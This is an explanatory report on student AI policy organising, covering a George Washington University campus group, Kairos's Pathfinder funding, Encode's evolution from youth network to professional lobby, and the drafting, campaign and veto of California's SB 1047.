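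In an exit survey, members gave the group an average of 8.3 out of 10 for teaching them about AI policy, 7.1 for advancing their careers and 8.7 overall. Those who could return the next semester rated their likely involvement at 4.3 out of 5. The founder recognised that these scores came from people who liked the group enough to stay. Students who tried it and left probably had a lower opinion of it.

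Members felt they had learned a lot, but nobody tested them at the beginning and the end. The founder estimated that most could not accurately explain what a token is (the unit of text that a language model processes) or how training a model differs from running it, and that many had not absorbed the main arguments about superintelligence. The founder would give both subjects more attention in future. Members may still have learned plenty about policy.

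The founder spent about 15 hours a week on the group, and over 25 in the busiest weeks. About five other organisers each spent roughly five hours a week. Together they spent around 40 hours a week on a group with a dozen regular members, though some of that time went into attending the events. The total cost was in the low thousands of dollars.

### Thirty-five students in Washington

From 9 to 12 April 2026, 35 students from East Coast universities, including five from George Washington University, attended the AI Policy DC Mini-Conference in Washington. The conference had speakers from think tanks, including RAND and the Center for a New American Security, as well as workshops and informal meals to help students enter AI policy careers.

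Eight students from around the country organised the event in less than three months, with one from Georgetown and one from the University of Wisconsin–Madison doing the most work. The founder of the George Washington group had argued against holding it that spring because there seemed to be too little time to find dozens of guests and spend a budget of thousands of dollars well. But it ran smoothly, and most participants and guests reported a good experience. It would take months to find out whether it helped anyone get a job.

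Two weeks earlier, four students at Harvard Kennedy School held a one-day AI policy symposium on geopolitics, governance and growth, which drew about 200 people from across Harvard. An event like that can introduce far more students to the subject than the Washington conference, which was better suited to students who had already decided on a policy career and needed to meet people in the field.

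### Mentors and money from Pathfinder

Many of the conference's organisers had met in January at a four-day retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area, part of Kairos's Pathfinder programme. The founder of the George Washington group doubts the conference would have happened without the retreat.

Pathfinder has existed in its present form since July 2025, when Kairos took over the funding of AI safety groups from Open Philanthropy and combined it with its own mentoring. A new group gets $500 at first. Its organisers then work out a longer-term budget with their mentor, covering costs such as room bookings and meals at events. The mentor has usually run a university group for at least a year. In the 2025 round, Pathfinder asked mentors to hold an hour-long call each week for three weeks, then keep in touch less often.

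Policy organisers apply in the same way as technical ones. For autumn 2026, each had to complete an application that took about an hour and included written answers and recorded replies to two short questions, according to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026).

A technical mentor may be little help with inviting a think-tank scholar or arranging an agency visit. The George Washington founder's mentor, Daniel King, worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank active in AI policy, and the two spoke every other week. Kairos also provided most of the group's money, which paid for food, transport and subscriptions to an AI coding tool for the writing fellows. The founder was very grateful for this support. Other policy organisers may have had mentors who knew less about Washington, and one participant's satisfaction does not show how well the mentoring works in general.

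Kairos now plans to fund regional organisers who each support a larger number of groups, and to help start more groups at leading universities.

### Careers that might have happened anyway

Campus groups hope to influence policy mainly through what their members go on to do. The founder of the George Washington group was fairly confident that at least three members were now heading for careers in AI safety or policy that they would not otherwise have pursued. This is a guess about what other people would have done, and the founder accepted that some talented members would have succeeded without the group.

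Georgia Tech's organisers have noticed that almost everyone in the group who completed a competitive fellowship, or who seems likely to work in AI safety for a long time, showed an interest early on. The organisers look for such people and give them extra help, including individual meetings, referrals and places at workshops. When one of them gets a job, it is hard to separate the effect of the help from that of the qualities the organisers noticed in the first place.

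Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, says work from the group's fellowship helped him apply to MATS, a research mentoring programme. His case concerns research, though, and a policy career may require different help.

Students can also get into policy by applying directly to programmes, without a campus group. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) invited applicants with no policy experience, and people who attended the previous year's workshop now work at or with the White House science office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several think tanks. But some students only learn about such programmes when a campus group invites a speaker, as George Washington University's group did with Horizon.

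Kairos has evidence from many more people. Using an automated search and checking each result by hand, it found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs in AI safety or policy after joining one of its programmes. It believes a large fraction of these moves were mainly due to its work, partly because many of the people had no other contact with the field, and partly because of surveys before and after its programmes. This is better evidence than one organiser's impression, but the total includes Kairos's large research mentoring programme and doesn't count policy organisers separately. People whose only contact with the field was Kairos might also have entered it another way.

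Government careers may also take too long to build. The George Washington founder suspects superintelligence could be only two or three years away, while a government career can take a decade. Kairos had a similar worry and once estimated that its most promising participants would need one to three years to make a difference. It now estimates five to nine months, because more of them are leaving university or their jobs to work on AI safety immediately. This estimate covers AI safety work in general and only the strongest participants, roughly the top 30% in Pathfinder. New graduates in government may have to wait much longer for real influence.

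Groups with more good applicants than places, such as Georgia Tech's policy fellowship in autumn 2025, could measure their effect more directly. Organisers could draw lots among applicants they rated about equally, then compare the later careers of those who got in with those who did not. One campus would have too few people for a clear answer, but Kairos supports enough groups to combine results from many.

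## How did Encode change from a student volunteer network into a professional lobby group?

Encode began in 2020 as a campaign by teenage volunteers against one California ballot measure. It grew into a network of about 1,300 students and began working on catastrophic risk in 2023. By the second half of 2026 it was a team of ten people, most of them in Washington, and its homepage no longer mentioned student chapters.

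### A campaign against bail algorithms

Around 2019 Revanur came across a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. The software was about twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white ones. Revanur told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in an interview reprinted in Encode Justice's *In the News*, that until then she had thought of algorithms as objective.

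Revanur campaigned against Proposition 25, the measure to replace cash bail with such software. California's legislature had passed the plan in 2018 as Senate Bill 10, but according to Vice, the bail industry campaigned to hold it up until voters could decide on it in November 2020. A no vote would stop the state from requiring the algorithms but would also keep cash bail, which Revanur considered unjust too.

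Revanur started Encode Justice that summer, at 15, to oppose the measure. She was joined by 15 other volunteers, most of whom she knew from school, according to Metz's September 2021 CNN story, *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*. The group held town halls, wrote opinion pieces, and phoned and texted voters. Mrudula Rapaka, a high-school student in Virginia, saw Revanur's Instagram posts and called Californians.

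The measure failed, with 56% of voters against it, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). A few dozen teenagers probably did not decide the result, since the margin was about 13 points and the bail industry, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Human Rights Watch also opposed the measure. Courts in at least 49 of California's 58 counties already had risk-assessment software, and the vote did not stop them from using it.

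### Chapters, phone banks and classroom talks

After the vote, Revanur kept the group together and turned its attention to facial recognition and surveillance in schools. Metz found that by September 2021 the group had merged with a smaller student group called Data4Humanity. Fifteen students led it, 12 of them still in high school. Volunteers held phone banks at weekends to lobby officials about particular policies, and that summer the leaders went to Washington to meet the staff of several senators.

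Other volunteers wrote to teachers and offered to speak to their classes over Zoom about topics like facial recognition and social media algorithms. They estimated that they reached more than 3,000 students in four months. In *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*, Quach (2024) asked Revanur how the group knew what young people wanted. Revanur pointed to these workshops, where presenters asked students how they used AI and how they felt about it. But students who have just heard a talk on the dangers of AI may be more worried than their peers.

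Chapters ran many campaigns of their own. The leader of the North Carolina chapter told the digital-rights group EFF (2024) that members had lobbied the town council of Cary to pass an ACLU model law on police surveillance. The members also lobbied the state legislature for a bill on social media addiction and young people's data, wrote a policy memo for legislators and the press, and collected students' accounts of surveillance at school. The French chapter sent the European Commission recommendations on international rules for AI.

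Kashyap Rajesh, a high-school student in Illinois, coordinated the chapters. Boston University's *Kashyap* reports that he oversaw more than 40 chapters and lobbied congressional offices in person. The number later passed 50, and he organised trips twice a year for chapter leaders to meet lawmakers and technology executives, according to Encode Justice's *Kashyap Rajesh*.

| Date | Members | Where they were | Source |
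|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020 | 10 to 30 (accounts differ) | Mostly California | Encode Justice, Metz |
| September 2021 | About 250 | More than 35 US states and 25 countries | Metz |
| May 2023 | 600 | 30 countries | Encode Justice |
| September 2023 | 800 | 30 countries | Encode Justice |
| January 2024 | 900 | 30 countries | Encode Justice |
| Mid-2024 | More than 1,000 | More than 40 US states and 30 countries | EFF |
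| Late 2024 | 1,300 | Every inhabited continent | Encode |

All these numbers seem to come from the group itself, which did not explain what counted as membership. The total may include both people who ran chapters and people who once filled in a form. The group also gave inconsistent figures for the reach of its workshops. In 2024 Encode Justice said they had reached more than 20,000 students, while a member quoted on the same page put the number at 5,000.

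### Why Revanur changed her mind about catastrophic risk

In 2020 Revanur expected society to hand more and more decisions to AI, and thought the danger was that AI would not be good enough to make them. Friends tried to persuade her that much more capable systems could be catastrophic. She told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that she had dismissed the idea because she did not believe AI would become that capable.

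ChatGPT came out during her first year at college. Using language models every day, rather than any particular argument, showed her how wrong she had been, and she began to worry that society was underestimating AI. She now thinks that campaigning from such a young age made it harder to ask whether she was wrong, and she advises other advocates to spend time with people who will disagree with them.

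In May 2023 Revanur gave Politico a slightly different account, in which the turning point was a *New York Times* article from that February about a chatbot that behaved seductively and manipulatively. The two accounts are compatible, and both place the change within months of ChatGPT's release. Revanur had just organised a letter in which ten youth groups asked Congress and the White House to put more young people on AI oversight boards. She told Politico that Encode Justice had been "somewhat skeptical" about the risks of generative AI, and described the letter as the point where "we're pivoting".

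That October Encode Justice made a joint statement with the Future of Life Institute, which had called in March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The statement, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), asked Congress to require developers of general-purpose AI to obtain a federal licence, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would test for bias and manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to show that it was safe and fair and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

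Licensing let the group take up catastrophic risk without giving up its earlier causes, since one regulator would deal with both. Licensing is also much stricter than the state laws Encode later helped to pass, which mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

### The AI 2030 agenda

In May 2024 five members aged 19 to 22 published a list of 22 things they wanted governments and companies to do by 2030. Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *AI 2030*, grouped them under five headings:

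- **Trust and human connection (nine demands).** Companies should label AI-generated content, limit deepfakes and let people opt out of chatbots and content algorithms. Governments should require political advertisers to disclose their use of AI.
- **Rights and freedoms (four).** Independent auditors should check whether systems that affect people's rights treat groups fairly, and people should be able to seek redress.
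- **Work and the economy (three).** Governments should set up a global retraining fund and be ready to consider a universal basic income.
- **Weapons (two).** A treaty should ban fully autonomous offensive weapons.
- **International cooperation (four).** A global authority should set safety standards and monitor large-scale computing resources, and a research institute modelled on CERN should make AI more controllable and fair. In the meantime, each country should test the most advanced systems and make negligent developers liable.

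Signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A campus AI safety group in Chile also signed.

Catastrophic risk appears mostly under the last two headings, so it was still a small part of the programme a year after the pivot. Revanur told Quach that the list was also Encode Justice's to-do list. She expected the global authority to take years and to meet resistance from other countries.

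Encode has since worked on a narrower set of issues. Its 2026 homepage lists eight recent wins, including three state laws on frontier models, a federal law against deepfake pornography and a provision on AI in nuclear weapons systems. None deals specifically with courts, policing or surveillance, the subjects on which Encode Justice built its network, and none is an international agreement. Encode now leaves Proposition 25 out of its founding story and says that Revanur started the organisation because she realised that advocacy would be crucial to "making AI go well", a phrase common among people who work on AI safety.

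### A new name and a professional staff

In January 2024 Revanur, who had chosen the name Encode Justice, said it stood for building justice into AI systems from the start and that it still held true. By October the group was calling itself Encode. It does not seem to have explained publicly why it dropped "Justice".

Encode also changed how it described itself in the same few months. In a press release that autumn, it still called itself "the world's first and largest youth movement for safe and responsible artificial intelligence". In a press release about the nuclear weapons provision at the end of the year, it called itself a "leading voice in responsible AI development and national security" and did not mention young people. But Billen still introduced Encode to California legislators as youth-led in September 2025.

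An earlier version of Encode's 2026 team page listed seven people. A later one listed ten, with seven in Washington and one each in Sacramento, San Francisco and Boston. Several had already worked in government. Brian McGrail, the senior policy counsel, had advised the deputy secretary of commerce and clerked for two federal judges. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel, had worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee. Seve Christian, who directs California policy, had spent seven years in the state legislature and was the lead legislative staffer on SB 53.

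In 2023 Revanur complained to the *Washington Post* that policymakers gave too much weight to credentials like these, including doctorates and years on Capitol Hill, and too little to young people's experience of growing up with technology. South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030* reported that members also faced what she called "age bias" in how others saw their work. Hiring experienced staff is one way to get around this bias, though Revanur has not given that as a reason for hiring them.

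### Why Encode gave up volunteer organising

The reason she gives is that volunteers produced too little. She told 80,000 Hours that unpaid high-school and college students were hard to motivate and that their work was hard to turn into political results. The network could get many people to call their member of Congress, but she decided that the benefits did not justify the effort.

She also doubted that any group could honestly claim to be the voice of the people on AI, because people's views differ so much and are often vague. Encode now brings together organisations that already have firm positions, such as child-safety groups, and lets them speak for themselves. Billen runs monthly calls to coordinate hundreds of these allies.

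Her interviewer suggested that a grassroots campaign might make better use of the public's growing anger about AI. Revanur knows better than anyone how much work the network took, but she was defending her own decision, and Encode has not published a comparison of what volunteers and staff achieved. The best outside evidence that the students had influence comes from Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. She said that Encode Justice brought policy issues "to life" by describing facial-recognition cameras in school hallways and the anxiety that constant surveillance caused. Professional staff could not have drawn on the same experience. However, the blueprint was voluntary, which fits Revanur's complaint that the work seldom led to binding rules.

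Encode's record before the change also complicates her argument. Encode said it had helped bring about local limits on surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle. Members spoke at a public hearing before Minneapolis banned its police from using facial recognition, but their testimony may have made no difference. Encode also co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024, when it still had its chapters. It could therefore run a volunteer network and take part in the negotiations at the same time, at least for a while, though doing both may have stretched a small organisation.

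Former volunteers seem to have said little in public about the decision. The testimonials Encode Justice published in 2024 came from people who were members at the time, and the group chose them to promote itself. One praised the chapters for working in local communities while most AI policy organisations were "cloistered away in Silicon Valley or DC". Most of Encode's staff now work in Washington, so that member might well have regretted the change.

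### What became of the chapters

Encode does not appear to have announced an end to its chapters. After the name change, Encode's *Our Chapters* still had a map of them and invited students to start more. Rajesh's roles give a better idea of the timing of the change. In his last year of high school, he was vice president of global chapter programs. By his second year at Cornell, probably 2025–26, he was vice president of public education, and Encode's *Kashyap Rajesh* credited him with having "pioneered the chapter program". He is on neither of the 2026 team pages.

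The chapters probably faded as their leaders graduated and the central organisation turned to other work. They had always been autonomous, so a few may have carried on. Encode still works with students, but a trip like Billen's to Sacramento in 2025 requires only a few students for a few days, not a permanent network in 30 countries.

Encode is still youth-led in that young people hold its top jobs. Revanur was 19 in mid-2024, and Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, now the co-executive directors, were 22. All three helped write AI 2030, and Billen had been one of the group's student advisers on democracy while at American University. But in 2021 nearly all the leaders were in high school, and as late as 2024 every member was under 25. Encode now calls itself "a small advocacy team", and none of its ten staff biographies mentions current study. The last student listed on the team page was Revanur,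 then a Stanford senior, and the newer version of the page describes her degree in the past tense.

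## What did Encode do for California's SB 1047, and why was the bill vetoed?

Encode was one of three organisations that co-sponsored SB 1047, Scott Wiener's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk from AI. Its leaders testified in all four policy committees that heard the bill, answered critics in public and helped gather support from unions and actors. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

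### What the final bill required

The bill applied to developers that trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds, apart from adjustments for inflation.

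The developer's main duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Comparable harms also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

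The bill required the developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for dangerous capabilities and when it would order a shutdown. The company had to publish the protocol but could redact trade secrets and details that might endanger the public. The shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, not those that other people had downloaded.

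Under the bill, the developer had to assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk, but it made this judgement itself and did not need a licence. From 2026, an independent auditor would check its compliance every year. The developer also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.

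Employees could take their concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and companies could not stop them from doing so or punish them for it. This protection covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. It also applied to warnings about dangerous models that were too small to fall under the rest of the bill.

The attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations, but they applied only when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases, the attorney general could still ask a court to order the developer to comply.

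### How the bill changed between March and August

The bill was more complicated at first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, explains that before training a model, developers would first have to decide whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities in it. Those that could would certify this under penalty of perjury and avoid most of the other duties.

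Industry associations called this a catch-22, because a developer could not test a model before training it and could not train it before declaring it safe. The committee's staff replied that this was a misreading, since a developer that could not rule out danger could still train the model if it put safeguards in place. The staff did accept that some of the language was arguably too vague, and suggested that Wiener consider stronger oversight, perhaps including compulsory audits.

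By June the bill had a fixed $100 million threshold and no longer offered this exemption from the safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows that the committee's amendments also required third-party audits from 2028. The final bill brought the start date forward to 2026, so the audit requirements became stricter as the bill advanced.

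Most of the August amendments went the other way. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, set them out for the public.

| Subject | Before August | After August |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law |
| Fines | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or with an imminent threat |
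| Compliance statements | Under penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Fine-tuning by others | Threshold based on computing power alone | Spending must also exceed $10 million |
| Safety protocols and audit reports | Sent to the state | Published with redactions |
| Specific tests | Set out before training | Recorded before release |
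| Prices for cloud computing and model access | Uniform public price lists | No requirement |

Consumer Watchdog attributed several of these changes to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in June that such a law was premature. After the amendments, the company wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

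Nathan Calvin is now Encode's general counsel, but in 2024 he worked on SB 1047 for another co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. His work on the bill was therefore part of that organisation's contribution rather than Encode's.

### Encode's witnesses

The votes below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and the testimony dates come from CalMatters' *Sneha Revanur* and *Sunny Gandhi*.

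| Date in 2024 | Stage | Vote | Encode's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 | Revanur testifies |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 | Gandhi testifies |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 | |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 | |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 | Revanur testifies |
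| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 | Gandhi testifies |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 | |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 | Gandhi has just replied to House Democrats |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | | Joint statement with the other co-sponsors |

Wiener's press releases gave slightly different counts for the last two floor votes: 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. By either set of counts, opposition had grown since May, when only one senator voted no, even though Wiener had weakened much of the bill in the meantime.

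On 18 June Revanur appealed to the Assembly committee on behalf of her generation and made a legal argument for SB 1047. She said the bill would clarify developers' duty of care by building on existing tort law, the law on compensation for harm. The largest companies had already made similar promises voluntarily, she said, so the state should turn them into law. The second witness was Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, who had founded an AI start-up. According to CalMatters' transcript, Kagan argued that careful companies that keep voluntary promises fall behind rivals that ignore them.

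The co-sponsors also divided the work in their written arguments for the April hearing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cited warnings from scientists and from METR, which had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Economic Security California Action wrote about competition, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled much of the cloud computing that smaller companies needed. It wanted the price rules that Wiener dropped in August. In the passage that the committee quoted from its letter, Encode summarised the safeguards, stressed that they would apply only to models larger than any yet released, and did not mention young people.

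Encode also took part in private negotiations. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the organisation was "in the room" for many of them, though she credited Wiener with the final decisions. She did not name any clause in SB 1047 that resulted from Encode's work. The testimony is therefore the best-documented part of that work, but nobody has shown that it changed a vote. There may have been few votes to change, since the first three committees approved the bill with no votes against.

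Two campus groups outside California, AISST at Harvard and MAIA at MIT, also appear on the Senate committee's April list of the bill's supporters. Their support probably mattered much less to legislators than that of California's unions, but it shows that some groups that teach AI policy have also taken sides on a bill.

### Unions, actors and an open letter

The District Council of Iron Workers already supported the bill in April, and a representative of the service workers' union SEIU endorsed it at the June hearing. By September the supporters also included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the California Federation of Labor Unions, more than 180 artists, more than 100 youth leaders and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint statement by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and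 Economic Security California Action, lists these supporters. More than 4,000 people phoned the governor's office in September to ask him to sign.

Revanur said in 2026 that "we" did a lot of work to win over unions and Hollywood actors and to coordinate letters of support. She may have meant Encode or all three co-sponsors. The joint statement listed a contact at the Center for AI Safety for journalists who wanted to interview the actors, so Encode did not run this part of the campaign alone. Another organisation, Accountable Tech, sponsored a petition with more than 7,000 signatures.

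Encode's name does appear on one piece of work with an actor, the September opinion piece *Governor Newsom’s Chance to Lead on AI Safety*. Revanur wrote it with Jason George, an actor on *Grey's Anatomy* and a member of SAG-AFTRA's national board. They compared AI developers to makers of electric cars, who test batteries for explosions before selling them. They also pointed out that OpenAI had just rated a new model "medium" risk for helping to create chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, up from "low" for its predecessor.

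George and Revanur acknowledged that Newsom had recently signed two bills to protect performers' digital likenesses. SB 1047 offered performers no such protection, so their support for it may have reflected a broader distrust of AI companies. That would have made the coalition more useful to Encode than one built on members' direct interests.

### The opponents' case

Google, Meta, OpenAI and much of the venture capital industry opposed the bill, as did some well-known researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that Gandhi had not expected so much opposition and thought Encode was asking for "super-reasonable" things.

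Critics objected that the bill's duties were vague and that they did not know what a developer would have to do to comply. Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI start-up, objected to a "small unelected board" enforcing unclear standards on a whim, and to the threat of perjury. The August amendments removed the perjury clause but kept the board and enlarged it. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts already use, and listed factors for courts to consider, such as whether a company's protocol was worse than those of its rivals. Developers still could not know in advance how a court would apply the standard to AI.

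The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee in June that the bill punished developers for misuse by others, although they were only one of many parties involved. The amendments partly met this objection. A developer would be liable only for harm that its own model had caused or "materially enabled", and a company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model would be responsible for the result. Below that amount, the original developer would remain responsible. Removing a model's safeguards often costs far less than that, so the original developer would still have had to plan for the most likely kind of tampering.

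This remaining liability mattered most to developers who publish their models' weights, because they cannot recall a model or see what people do with it. The House Science Committee Democrats argued that the bill would push developers towards closed systems, although openness helps outsiders study a model's safety. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, added that groups of researchers and public bodies train large models as well as big companies. Supporters answered that the shutdown rule did not apply to downloaded copies and that small fine-tuning projects had no duties under the bill. These were good answers for people who modify open models, but less so for those who publish them, because the bill was meant to make developers hesitate before publishing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

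**Start-ups.** Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) warned that the bill would limit competition and slow innovation. In June, a witness from a small weather-forecasting company in San Diego conceded that the bill would not cover its model. The company worried about indirect effects, such as the state shutting down a large model on which smaller firms had built their products. Wiener replied that the $100 million threshold kept start-ups out. That was true of the legal duties, but it did not address the witness's point about dependence on larger companies. The August amendments eased this concern a little by removing shutdown and deletion from the listed court remedies, though judges kept a general power to issue orders.

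Jeffries wanted laws on particular applications, such as autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and voice-cloning scams, rather than on AI models. Wiener said that other bills dealt with problems like deepfakes and discrimination, and that one bill could not do everything. A stronger reply is that someone planning a biological attack is already breaking the law, and a rule about uses would take effect too late to help, whereas a developer can look for the danger before releasing a model. But this works only if the developer's tests are good enough to find it. No amendment could have satisfied critics who opposed any regulation of models.

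Some opponents said there was no problem for the state to solve. Chamber of Progress called the threats "speculative fiction". The Senate committee's staff replied that leading scientists and the companies' own executives had warned about them. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, agreed that AI safety was important but wanted to leave it to the federal government.

### Gandhi's reply to the House Democrats

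In August eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, published her own statement against it. Opposition from such prominent members of the governor's own party was a serious problem for the campaign.

Before the Assembly vote, Gandhi, then Encode's vice president of political affairs, replied on its behalf in *Setting the Record Straight*. He first argued that members of a Congress that had failed to regulate technology should not stop a state from trying. If they thought states were the wrong place for such rules, he wrote, they could pass a federal law that overrode SB 1047. Encode has since spent much of its time fighting federal preemption, but Gandhi was inviting Congress to regulate the same risks, not to remove state laws without replacing them.

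Gandhi also corrected specific claims, including the members' statement that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. He replied that some guidance had come out in July and that the bill did not make it compulsory. The final text supports him, since it only required developers to "consider" such guidance. But the March version had required them to follow it, so the objection may have been based on an earlier draft.

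Gandhi responded to the warning that companies would leave California by saying that moving their headquarters would not help, because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. A company would have to give up the world's fifth-largest economy to escape it. But the members had also suggested that companies might decline to release models in California, and he replied only that this would make no business sense.

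Gandhi was less careful about the evidence of danger, writing that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons. Two months earlier, Kagan, speaking for another co-sponsor, had told legislators that current models did not pose the risks the bill addressed but that the next generation might. Kagan's more modest claim was easier to defend and enough to justify a law about future models.

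Gandhi drew on Encode's position as a youth group in his reply, telling the members that young people had warned about social media for years and had to live with the result of inaction. He asked the members to withdraw their opposition if the bill passed the Assembly. Newsom vetoed it a month later, with no public sign that they had done so.

### Did 77% of voters support the bill?

Gandhi cited a poll in which 77% of likely California voters supported SB 1047. The co-sponsors used the same figure in their statement on the veto but omitted the word "likely". Neither document included the question's wording, the sample size or the pollster's name.

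The wording matters because few voters would have read the bill. Respondents have little reason to oppose a law if they hear only that it requires safety tests and holds companies responsible for disasters. They might answer differently if the question also mentioned damage to open-source software or uncertainty about what companies must do. Even an accurate question can favour one side if it describes the bill's aims but not its drawbacks.

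Opponents dismissed the polling as biased, since groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted all of it. The Guardian's *Newsom vetoes landmark AI safety bill backed by Californians*, an opinion piece in favour of the bill, acknowledges this but says that six statewide polls had presented arguments for and against. In September one of the sympathetic pollsters worked with an opponent of the bill to test the opposing arguments, and 62% of Californians still supported it.

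That result is the most persuasive of the set because a critic helped make the test fair. It suggests that a majority liked the idea of the bill, though by a smaller margin than the campaign advertised. The 15-point gap between 62% and 77% may not be due only to the wording, since the polls were taken at different times and may have sampled different people. Expressing support in a poll also takes little effort, and none of the polls measured how many voters would remember a veto, which Newsom had to consider.

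### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

His second reason was that the bill's strict standards applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. They covered "even the most basic functions" if a large system carried them out. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and pointed to work by the US AI Safety Institute and his own agencies.

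Newsom vetoed the bill but remained open to state regulation of catastrophic risk. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a disaster before acting, and said that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

Wiener said that Newsom's veto message criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. That is a fair description, but the two objections are compatible. A law that classified systems by risk could be stricter on a small biology model and more lenient on a large model that summarises emails. It would also be harder to write, because officials would need a reliable way to recognise a dangerous small model. Covering such models would have meant regulating some of the start-ups that opponents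 wanted to protect, and Wiener had added the $100 million threshold partly to reassure them.

Newsom was right that the bill could not adapt to such models, because a state agency could change the computing threshold starting in 2027 but could not lower the $100 million minimum. His complaint about basic functions was weaker. The bill required a developer to assess a model for catastrophic risks, and it did not impose new duties each time someone used the model for a simple task.

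Wiener also complained that the governor's office could have given this advice while there was still time to change the bill. In July he had told Goldman he was in contact with the administration and would welcome its feedback. If the office had stated its conditions then, the co-sponsors could at least have decided whether to accept them.

Many supporters thought lobbying was the real reason for the veto. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the power of a rich industry. The Guardian piece reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired lobbyists with close ties to Newsom, and suggested that Pelosi's statement had probably decided the outcome. Newsom did face lobbying and pressure from Congress, and his argument about models and uses resembles one critics had made for months. But this doesn't show that the lobbying or pressure changed his mind, since he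 could have found the argument convincing on his own.

The legislature did not override the veto. The Senate had passed the final version with more than the two thirds needed for an override, but the Assembly had passed it with 48 votes, short of the 54 needed.

### "Too aggressive too soon"

In 2024 Encode and its partners described SB 1047 as common sense, and Wiener called it a "light touch" bill. Revanur sounded less sure in 2026, when she told 80,000 Hours that politics depends on doing things in the right order and knowing when you make things worse "by being too aggressive too soon". She said there was "some story" in which SB 1047 had done this, and that Encode was being careful not to repeat it.

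She did not think the bill had been extreme, since it could have been much stronger in many ways and did not propose strict liability, which would hold even careful developers liable. But she learned that the word "liability" alone was politically toxic. She now prefers to start with something a few companies already do voluntarily and make it compulsory for all of them.

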